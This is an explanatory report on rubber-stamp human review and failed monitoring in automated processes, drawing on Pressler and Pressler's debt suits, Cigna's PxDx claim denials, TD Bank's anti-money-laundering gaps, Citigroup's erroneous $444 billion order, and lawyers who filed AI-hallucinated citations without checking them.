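Unlike Michigan's agency, the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler had a person approve every case, though sometimes in seconds. Its software and support staff prepared hundreds of thousands of debt-collection suits for a lawyer to sign. Journalists have reported similarly quick approvals by doctors at the health insurer Cigna. The evidence about the law firm is much stronger, because a judge ruled on one of its cases on largely undisputed facts. Public information about Cigna's reviews comes only from press findings and allegations in unfinished lawsuits, which Cigna disputes.

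### What a lawyer's signature tells the recipient

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans misleading statements in debt collection, including a false implication that a message comes from a lawyer. Courts developed the doctrine of *meaningful attorney involvement* from this ban. A lawyer's signature on a collection letter implies that a lawyer has reviewed the case and considers it suitable for legal action. If no lawyer has done so, the letter is misleading even if the debt is real.

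In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), federal judge Kevin McNulty traced the doctrine's history, including *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993). That case concerned a letter about a $9.42 magazine bill, one of about a million that a debt collector sent each year for the same publisher. A lawyer had approved the form letter and the computer procedure that produced it, but nobody had reviewed the individual debtor's file. An appeals court found the letter misleading because the signature implied that the lawyer had formed an opinion about that debtor's case.

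In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), computers checked the data for gaps and bankruptcies, and the lawyer then did look at nearly all the printouts, for perhaps a few seconds each. Another appeals court agreed that this was only a "veneer" of compliance. The lawyer had looked for errors in the creditor's data without independently assessing whether anyone owed the debt.

Those cases concerned letters. McNulty had to decide whether the doctrine also covered lawsuits, and found the statute's wording broad enough to include a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. There is a reasonable argument against extending the doctrine this way, and McNulty called such arguments "by no means frivolous." Once a creditor sues, the case is before a judge, and court rules already govern what lawyers may file.

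He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. He based this standard on court rules about what a lawyer's signature certifies. Judges later applied the same kind of rule to lawyers who filed AI-written citations without checking them.

### Four seconds for one complaint

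Midland Funding, which had bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt, said he owed $8,021.57. It sent Pressler the basic account data electronically, including Bock's name and address, the balance and recent payments. The data then went through several checks.

| Step | Who or what did it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Support staff | Whether any required data was missing |
| First automated check | Outside vendor's software | Death, bankruptcy, valid address, duplicate claims |
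| Second automated check | Pressler's software | Whether the debtor still owed a balance or had hired a lawyer |
| Collection letter | Support staff | Accuracy of the letter |
| Approval for suit, 35 days later | Support staff | The same data, disputes, the deadline for suing, the client's restrictions |
| Preparation of the complaint | Support staff, using standard forms | Address, county, deadline, bankruptcy |
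| Final approval | One lawyer | Whether the complaint matched the data, and any warnings from earlier steps |

The lawyer, Ralph Gulko, had the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the data on another. If they matched and there were no warnings, Gulko typed "GD", for "good", which added an electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. Computer records show that Bock's file was open for four seconds on 20 October 2011. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approved 663 and rejected 10, an override rate of 1.5%.

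McNulty's opinion gives a review time only for Bock's complaint, which took four seconds. At that rate, the day's 673 reviews would have taken about 45 minutes, but other complaints may have taken longer. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission later described four seconds as Gulko's average, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015).

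An upper limit on review time requires fewer assumptions. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or other work, Gulko could have spent an average of at most 43 seconds on each of the 673 complaints. On a typical day of 300 to 400 complaints, the limit would be 72 to 96 seconds. Gulko testified to reviewing as many as 1,000 on some days, which would leave 29 seconds each.

### What nobody in the chain had read

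Pressler's main defense was that the lawyer's look came at the end of a long process. The firm repeated this argument in a 2016 statement, which American Banker published as *Law Firm Responds to CFPB's Legal Action*. The firm compared the lawyer to a doctor who makes a quick diagnosis after a nurse has taken the patient's vital signs, arranged tests and recorded the history.

Some of the earlier checks were useful. A bankruptcy search, for example, could stop a suit that the firm had no right to bring. But Pressler's staff mostly checked that the client's data was complete and consistent, whereas a nurse examines the patient and gives the doctor new measurements. Nobody at the firm read Bock's card agreement, which could have shown whether there was a legal basis to collect and which state's law applied. Nobody read the agreement that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland either, although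 the complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the account. More people checking the same data wouldn't have filled those gaps.

The firm's 2016 statement said that other lawyers took part in the earlier steps. In Bock's case, it was undisputed that none had.

McNulty did not object to the automation. He wrote that the law does not "enshrine outmoded business methods", and that he might have given the four seconds less weight if the lawyer had learned the relevant contents of the agreements in some other way. If Midland had bought, say, 5,000 accounts under one contract, all with the same card terms, a lawyer could have studied the contract and terms once, and software could have confirmed that each debtor's account was among those sold. A short final review of each complaint might then have been reasonable.

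Pressler's lawyer also argued on appeal that the firm had sued the right person for the right amount in the right place, according to insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors. Bock had settled the debt case for $3,000, but that doesn't establish how much he owed. McNulty considered the complaint's accuracy irrelevant because the complaint misleadingly implied that a lawyer had reviewed the case. Courts applying this doctrine can therefore penalize a firm for failing to review a case without proof that the failure led to a wrong result.

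### What happened on appeal

The appeals court never decided whether four seconds was enough, and its opinion does not discuss attorney review. While the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* that a person suing in federal court needs a "concrete" injury, and that a bare violation of a legal procedure may not qualify. In July 2016, the appeals court sent the case back so that McNulty could decide whether Bock had suffered such an injury (Rendell, 2016, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*).

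The district court upheld its original ruling in May 2017, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*. Mondaq's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* explains that the court found the lack of meaningful attorney involvement had itself caused a concrete injury. *Bock* is strong evidence of how one firm worked, but a trial court's decision does not bind other judges.

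### The 2016 order against Pressler

The CFPB investigated the firm separately and reached a much broader settlement in April 2016. It found that Pressler had filed hundreds of thousands of suits in New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania between 2009 and 2014. According to the CFPB, the firm relied on automated claim preparation and support staff to determine whom to sue, and its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, sometimes under 30 seconds. Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer* reports that only 19 of the firm's more than 300 employees were lawyers, and that the agency took the review times from the firm's own software.

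In a stipulation published by the CFPB (2016), the firm and two of its partners agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. They paid $1 million, and their debt-buying client, New Century Financial Services, paid $1.5 million. Pressler pointed out that the order required no refunds to consumers and invalidated no court judgments. It also accused the agency of applying a new interpretation of the law to past conduct.

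The CFPB found that Pressler and New Century knew some of the debt portfolios contained unreliable or false information. It also found that the firm won the vast majority of its suits by default because the people it sued, like most of those affected in Michigan, did not contest the claims against them. Those wins were therefore poor evidence that the firm's claims were sound.

The order bars the firm from suing or threatening to sue until it has obtained and reviewed documents showing that the debt is accurate and enforceable. The CFPB had obtained a similar ban three months earlier against another collection firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates. Pressler objected that courts accept electronic data and that lawyers don't need to have the documents when they file. McNulty had agreed in *Bock* that a lawyer doesn't need all the proof when filing, but only if the lawyer has made a reasonable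 inquiry.

The order also requires an electronic record showing that the lawyer who signs a complaint logged in to the firm's system and opened the consumer's file, according to Burr & Forman's *Do We Want the CFPB to Regulate the Practice of Law?*. One of the firm's lawyers must review the documents, analyze the facts and law, and certify in writing that the suit complies with the order.

A log-in record is weak evidence that a lawyer reviewed a file. Gulko's system had already recorded him opening Bock's file, and a lawyer could meet that part of the order by opening a file for four seconds. The document requirement is more useful because it gives the lawyer evidence that the old process left out. Before obtaining a default judgment, the firm must also file account information with the court, where a judge can check it. The order binds only Pressler, but Smith Debnam's *CFPB Penalizes Yet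 Another Debt Collection Law Firm* treats it as guidance for the rest of the industry.

Pressler comes close to an undeclared hand-off. Court rules required the lawyer to inquire into each claim, but in practice software and support staff chose whom to sue. Automation was not the only cause, since staff did part of the work. The firm also disclosed in its first letter to Bock that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account, but the complaint that followed had a lawyer's signature and no such warning.

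### Cigna's medical reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation based on internal documents and former executives of the insurer. It describes a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares a treatment with the diagnosis on the claim. If Cigna's coverage policy does not accept that combination, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign off on a denial.

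Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise. According to the documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

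At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's statement that denying 50 claims at once took ten seconds. At the reported average, 50 claims would take a minute. The average may therefore come from dividing the time spent on whole batches by the number of claims. If so, it doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for about a second.

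Cigna set much longer time targets for other work. According to a later ProPublica article, internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and some medical directors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. At four minutes each, 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 67 doctors working 150 hours a month for two months. Advance approvals may be harder than the routine claims PxDx handled, so this calculation shows the scale of the difference, not how many doctors Cigna should have had.

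Cigna gave its fullest answer in a lawsuit by patients in California, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but did not offer another figure. Cigna said that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services and sends doubtful claims to medical directors, who see the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and may approve the denial if they agree. It also argued that its policies already reflect medical research, its letters explain each denial, and its doctors would reverse a denial if an appeal showed that the treatment was necessary. In 2023 it had said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

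Helping to write a policy is not the same as reviewing a particular patient's claim, though Cigna is right that doctors don't need to repeat the research behind the policy each time. In *Clomon*, the lawyer had likewise approved a general procedure, and the court found that this did not justify a signature on each letter. *Clomon* doesn't govern health insurance, so the outcome for Cigna depends on state law and the patients' plans.

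### The lawsuits and state law at the end of 2026

At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the California case, ruling that the patients had not adequately supported their claim that Cigna owed them benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs, agreeing with Cigna that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

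Two claims survived, though the judge did not decide whether they were true. One alleges that Cigna broke its duty under federal benefits law to follow plan documents and act solely in members' interests. The other alleges an unfair business practice, because California requires licensed physicians to decide whether care is medically necessary.

A third plaintiff, who had brought both claims, left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Of the two who remained, only one had brought the California claim. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask permission to represent a larger group and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The trial was set for 30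 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases.

California has also tightened its law since the denials that ProPublica described. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires health plans to have licensed clinicians, not AI or other software, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. It sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could still argue that a doctor who signed 50 denials in a minute had decided each case. After the March 2025 ruling, NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* reported that several other state legislatures were considering rules on AI in coverage decisions.

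### Whether review time can prove that nobody reviewed

An approval time proves that no review happened only if it was too short for the required work. The allegations and demand in the complaint against Bock are about 70 words long. Reading them once at a typical 250 words a minute takes about 17 seconds, before any comparison with the data, so four seconds was too short for a careful reading, however experienced the lawyer. McNulty reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic, but he also relied on the undisputed fact that nobody had read the underlying agreements.

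A high volume of cases is weaker evidence that a lawyer was not involved. With up to 43 seconds for each complaint, Gulko could in principle have read all 673. McNulty mentions *Richardson v. Midland Funding* (2013), in which a Maryland judge dismissed a similar claim, finding too little detail about how the lawyer and firm reviewed their cases. Pressler cited that case to argue that being the lawyer of record in about 11,668 collection cases does not by itself prove a lack of involvement.

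Simple cases may also need very little time. Suppose a policy covers a blood test for three diagnoses, and a claim lists a different one. A doctor can confirm the mismatch in two seconds. If the law requires only that, the review is adequate, though the doctor adds little to what the software has already done. But if the doctor must also check the patient's records for a reason to allow the test, a doctor who never opens them has not done the required review, even if the claim looks simple. The dispute over Cigna's 1.2 seconds therefore depends heavily on what the doctor had to examine.

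An average can hide large differences between cases, but it still limits how many could have received a proper review. If such a review takes at least *m* seconds and the average time is *t*, then

share properly reviewed ≤ *t* ÷ *m*.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, Cigna's doctors could have properly reviewed at most 2% of the claims, or about 6,000 of 300,000, if a proper review takes at least 60 seconds. Reaching that limit would have meant spending a minute on each of those claims and no time on the rest. If ten seconds were enough, the limit would rise to 12%. Cigna could challenge the calculation by showing that the 1.2 seconds left out time doctors spent outside the system, or that a proper review takes only a second or two.

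Courts have avoided setting a minimum review time. In *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), an earlier case about a store card, an appeals court declined to say how much review a lawyer must do. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge focused on what the lawyer should have read, including the card agreement and the store's collection files. Under that approach, a slow review can also be inadequate if the lawyer doesn't read the relevant documents. If Gulko had spent ten minutes comparing Bock's complaint with Midland's data, he would still have had no evidence that Midland owned the debt.

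## TD Bank and Citigroup: monitoring that missed transactions and warnings that were overridden

At Pressler, every complaint at least appeared on a lawyer's screen. At TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, anti-money-laundering software never scanned most transactions, so analysts could not receive alerts about them. At Citigroup's London trading business, software flagged an order that was far too large, but the trader dismissed the 711 lines of warnings without scrolling past the first 18.

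The evidence about TD is unusually strong for a settlement. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy, accepted as true the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), and promised not to contradict it in public. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, published more detail in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), but there the bank admitted only the facts that are also in its plea.

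### How a bank looks for money laundering

US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. A bank with ten million customers cannot have people read every payment, so it runs transactions through software with rules called *scenarios*. One scenario might flag $10,000 or more arriving in a personal account within five business days. When transactions match a scenario, the software creates an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and closes it or sends it on for further investigation or a report to FinCEN.

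Before the software raises any alert, people have to choose which transactions it scans and set the thresholds. They also have to check that both still make sense as customers and products change. In one check, called threshold testing, staff examine activity just below a threshold. If the bank should have reported much of it, the threshold is too high.

TD failed at the work that people still had to do, deciding what its monitoring software should look at and testing whether it did. Using software to scan transactions was not itself an undeclared hand-off of oversight, because the Justice Department considers automated monitoring necessary for a bank of TD's size.

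### What TD's software did not scan

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD's software did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024. The unmonitored transactions numbered more than 14.6 billion and were worth over $18.3 trillion, 74% of the total value. The bank excluded all domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments, which include payroll deposits and automatic bill payments, along with most checks, transfers between TD accounts and numerous other types. It had begun restricting the monitoring as early as 2008, and most of these exclusions dated from about 2011.

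The two percentages differ because the unmonitored transactions were smaller, averaging about $1,250 against roughly $5,000 for the monitored ones. Most were presumably innocent, and the Justice Department describes them as a mix of lower and higher risk. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that TD failed to report accurately and on time. Dividing that by $18.3 trillion would not give a rate of missed crime, because some of the suspicious activity involved transaction types that the software did scan, and FinCEN counted only what it found.

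The software also checked some payments against thresholds they could hardly ever reach. In 2017 TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, and its customers moved more than $75 billion through it by 2023. In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged about $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out within five days, but Zelle customers could move no more than $10,000 in 30 days. The Justice Department concluded that such activity "effectively could not occur". That is slightly too strong, because under the $2,500 daily limit that FinCEN gives, a customer could have sent $9,000 in four days by using most of the monthly limit. TD expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios, but in July 2021 its executives told the OCC, the national bank regulator, that the bank was using them to monitor Zelle.

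### A monitoring system that stood still

According to the plea documents, TD added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN's account of the early years differs slightly, listing a dozen scenarios that the bank introduced between 2013 and 2015. But FinCEN also found that staff proposed six more between 2017 and 2021 and that the bank implemented none of them in that period.

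One scenario that TD had switched off looked for large cash deposits by businesses. Managers paused it in 2011, intending to adjust it and turn it back on, but it stayed off until late 2022. The Justice Department estimates that the scenario would have produced about 161 alerts on the main account of one money-laundering group, which deposited over $122 million in cash, and 271 on business accounts controlled by another.

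TD had also effectively stopped testing its thresholds by the beginning of 2018. From 2018 through 2022 it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios. In February 2018 another US bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped such tests. A senior TD compliance executive assured an internal committee that TD did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold".

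### Who knew about the gaps

An error in TD's coverage reports could have led some people to trust the software. The 2017 report recorded "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments. Later reports stated that the software covered ACH, but it covered only international ACH payments, a small part of the total. According to FinCEN, the error persisted because the bank never traced or tested which types of transaction the software covered. Tracing a single domestic payroll deposit through the system would probably have exposed the error.

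Many people knew about the gaps in TD's monitoring. In 2012, compliance staff proposed monitoring scenarios for domestic ACH payments, and an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the missing ACH and check monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. The OCC, the bank's internal auditors and three outside consultants also criticized the monitoring system between 2013 and 2021, although not all of them identified these particular gaps. So TD is only partly a case of misplaced trust in software, because senior compliance staff knew about the gaps and left them open. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told the boards about the main gaps until late in the period.

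Branch employees sometimes noticed what the software had missed. Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty to running a laundering scheme, and associates moved about $474 million through TD, often by bringing large amounts of cash to branches. In February 2021 an employee saw that the group had bought more than $1 million in bank checks with cash in one day and asked, "How is that not money laundering", and a colleague replied that it was.

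Branches could send such concerns to the compliance department on a referral form. The team that handled the forms was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager allowed it to tell branches to stop sending repeat referrals about particular customers, including Sze's group. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank had accepted the risk. That year, the head of US anti-money-laundering compliance also received reports showing the group's unusually large check purchases, but did not read them carefully, wrongly assuming that other executives received them too.

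### The cost of an alert

TD's budget policy made it hard for managers to fund work to close the gaps. The bank expected each department to keep its spending the same from year to year, which it called a "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose about 26%.

Even if the software is free, a new scenario strains a fixed budget because analysts have to read the alerts it generates. TD's analysts already had too many alerts, with more than 70,000 overdue in 2018. If each took half an hour, clearing them would have required about 20 people for a year. When staff reviewed the list of high-risk countries used to monitor cash machine withdrawals, they found that adding every missing country would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%. Management approved only changes to its high-risk-country scenarios that would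 not increase the number of false alarms. In late 2021 managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

TD left transactions out of its monitoring software, which reduced the number of alerts and made the bank's review capacity look better than it would have with proper monitoring. An inspector who compared the number of analysts with the number of alerts would have seen a shortage of analysts, but would have greatly underestimated it.

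TD discovered the size of that shortage while preparing to replace the software. In a test covering five and a half months in 2023, the new system would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one. A senior manager wrote "WOW" in response. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives received at least four presentations on the difference, but the bank began to act only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

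### TD's penalties and repairs

TD and its US parent agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.89 billion in fines and forfeiture. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. Because some payments count toward more than one penalty, the combined total is $3.1 billion, less than the sum of these amounts, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). The penalties cover inaccurate reports of cash transactions and employees who took bribes from launderers, as well as the monitoring gaps. The settlements also limited the bank's growth, as White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea by a Major Financial* (2024) explains.

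The bank replaced its head of US anti-money-laundering compliance, added scenarios and nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. It began introducing the new software in August 2024. When FinCEN issued its order that October, the bank had still not finished closing the gaps for ACH payments and checks. It also agreed to work under an independent monitor for three years.

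### Citigroup: how $58 million became $444 billion

Citigroup's mistake took less than 15 minutes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, investigated it, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks. According to the FCA, Citigroup's London firm did not dispute the regulator's findings and settled.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to balance the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into Citigroup's order system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares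 in 349 companies.

The trader checked the amount, but a separate fault made the mistake look correct. The field the trader checked normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

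At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. Only 18 lines were visible at once, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. Some warnings were *hard blocks*, which stopped an order whatever the trader did, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which the trader could override. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard-block warnings, which leaves 646 soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down.

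The most useful warning, a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. A trader who scrolled down to it would have read only that the system could not find the basket's value, because of the missing price data.

A second window then showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, for final confirmation. The trader clicked "OK". The number of warnings cannot explain this step, because the window was short and showed the correct total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The regulators do not report why the trader missed it. The trader may have become used to confirming without reading, or may have felt reassured by the earlier check.

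### What finally stopped the order

Automatic controls stopped most of the order, as the FCA's figures show.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

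The trading system also divided each order into small pieces to sell over the day. By the time the trader cancelled at 09:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people assigned to watch for such errors did not catch it. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to another desk at 08:48. Within about six seconds of the order entering the trading system, the covering desk's screen showed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. Nobody on the desk escalated them. Staff noticed the market falling and checked news services for the reason, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own order.

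A third team was monitoring for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied. The trader had found the mistake without help after noticing a large and growing short position on a risk screen at 09:07.

### The missing hard block

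A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk had hard blocks only for individual shares, with a value limit of $2 billion each, so a basket worth far more than $4 billion could pass if the order for each company's shares was below that limit.

Citigroup had also loosened a control in its trading system that suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from where it stood when the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error. A 5% limit would have reduced the amount sold. As at TD, a temporary change stayed in place because nobody was required to decide whether to keep it.

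Soft blocks are defensible because some unusual orders are legitimate, and a system that refused all of them would stop traders from serving clients. But a $4 billion limit on the whole basket would not have interfered with a $58 million trade, and it works whether or not the trader is paying attention. Here, taking a decision away from a person made the process safer, and a written limit made it clear who had set the rule.

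### Why traders stop reading warnings

Citigroup had evidence well before 2022 that traders were clicking through warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up and sent a basket with unintended price limits, causing a minor loss. The trader indicated that traders often received that pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

Suppose a trader receives ten pop-ups a day, or 2,500 in a year, and only one of them concerns a serious error. A trader who dismisses every one unread will be right 99.96% of the time. The trader will therefore learn to keep clicking, and the one serious warning will look much like the other 2,499.

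Managers could have looked for this habit by counting overrides. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was checking whether traders in another equities business, which used the same order system, were overriding soft blocks appropriately. A high override rate would be the worrying sign here, rather than a low one as at Pressler, because a trader who rejects almost all the software's warnings may not be reading them.

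The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all. The PRA had criticized the firm's controls repeatedly since 2018. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block for whole baskets in London, cut the limit for individual shares from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price-movement limit to 5%. The FCA's list of changes does not include a redesign of the pop-up.

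### More coverage can mean less reading

The difference between the two cases matters for choosing a remedy. If suspicious transactions are spread evenly, the share that an organization catches is

*caught* = *c* × *f* × *a*,

where *c* is the share of transactions that the software scans, *f* is the chance that it flags a suspicious one it has scanned, and *a* is the chance that a person acts on the flag. TD's main problem was a low *c*, so more careful analysts could have done little about it. Citigroup's software scanned the order and flagged it, but *a* was zero at the pop-up.

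Suppose a bank scans 8% of transactions, flags half of the suspicious ones it scans and acts on 90% of those flags. It catches 3.6% of all suspicious transactions. If analysts acted on every valid flag, it would catch only 4%, while doubling the coverage would raise the share to 7.2%. But doubling the coverage could also double the alerts. If the same analysts then acted on only 45% of the valid flags, the bank would again catch 3.6%. TD therefore needed more analysts as well as broader monitoring, and it estimated that it would need almost three times the staff.

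TD's investigators also dismissed some warnings. They closed alerts on one group of precious-metals customers if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", on the assumption that dealers in the same trade were doing ordinary business. Citigroup had gaps in its monitoring too, and in August 2022 the FCA fined its London firm £12.6 million because the firm had been unable to monitor some of its trading effectively for market abuse between 2015 and 2018.

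## Courts: lawyers who filed AI-written citations without checking them

Lawyers leave a more public trail than insurance doctors do, because opponents and judges read what they file. Legal arguments cite earlier court decisions and say where to find them. AI chatbots sometimes invent these citations, an error lawyers call a hallucination. Opponents have good reason to check citations, since a fake can discredit the whole argument, and judges usually read a decision before relying on it.

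US federal court rules also make clear that the lawyer should have checked the citations before that. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments. The Supreme Court has called this responsibility personal and nondelegable. As with the meaningful attorney involvement that courts expected of Pressler, a lawyer remains responsible for the result even though software may do much of the preparation.

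### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public list of these cases since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that a case qualifies only if a court found or implied in a decision that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

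Earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) and Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases listed worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| January 2026 | 719 | Social Science Space |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |
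| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The list keeps growing, but new cases may be arriving more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Part of that fall is probably due to delays in recording cases. The four figures total 1,390, leaving 944 cases from before 2026, yet the list had only 719 in January. If Charlotin added the other 225 late, roughly a quarter of the older cases, the counts for recent quarters will grow too.

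People representing themselves account for most of the entries. Of 1,492 US cases in October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885 (59%) involving such people and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US lawyer cases decided by October 2025 and found that, of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had two to 25 lawyers. We can therefore learn little from most entries about how an organization loses a check, because a solo lawyer usually has no second reviewer. The few cases from larger firms are more useful for that question.

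### Three lawyers at Butler Snow

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), Butler Snow, the law firm defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. The prisoner suing the official spotted the citations, and Judge Anna Manasco searched for each one and found none of them.

Three lawyers could have caught the problem before filing.

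| Lawyer | Part in the motions | Explanation for not checking |
|---|---|---|
| William Cranford | Wrote the drafts, then signed and filed them | He did not usually check citations that his supervisors added |
| Matthew Reeves, a partner | Added the ChatGPT citations | He called it a serious error in judgment |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Skimmed one motion and did not read the other | Reeves had already reviewed it, and whoever adds a citation is expected to verify it |

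The group's custom left the accuracy of a citation entirely to the person who added it. Cranford corrected the grammar in Reeves's additions. Lunsford replied within about 15 minutes of receiving the draft, and later acknowledged that he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer.

That admission explains why adding reviewers can make a check less likely. Suppose a lawyer working alone checks the citations in 90% of filings. If three lawyers share the work, and each independently checks only 30% of the time because the others are there, the chance that at least one of them checks a filing falls to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

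Since June 2023, Butler Snow's written AI policy had required lawyers to get written permission from their practice group leader before using AI for research, and to verify the results fully by traditional methods. Lunsford had never received a request. That could have meant that nobody in the group was using ChatGPT for research or that somebody was using it without asking, and the firm had no evident way to tell which. The firm also had no policy on whose names appeared under a filing. One motion listed a lawyer who had played no part in it, which Cranford said was a mistake.

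The habit of not checking citations predated ChatGPT. Lunsford told the court that over almost 15 years, most of the citations he and Reeves added had come from earlier briefs. This was fairly safe as long as someone had checked those briefs. When Reeves took citations from ChatGPT instead, his colleagues treated them as they had before.

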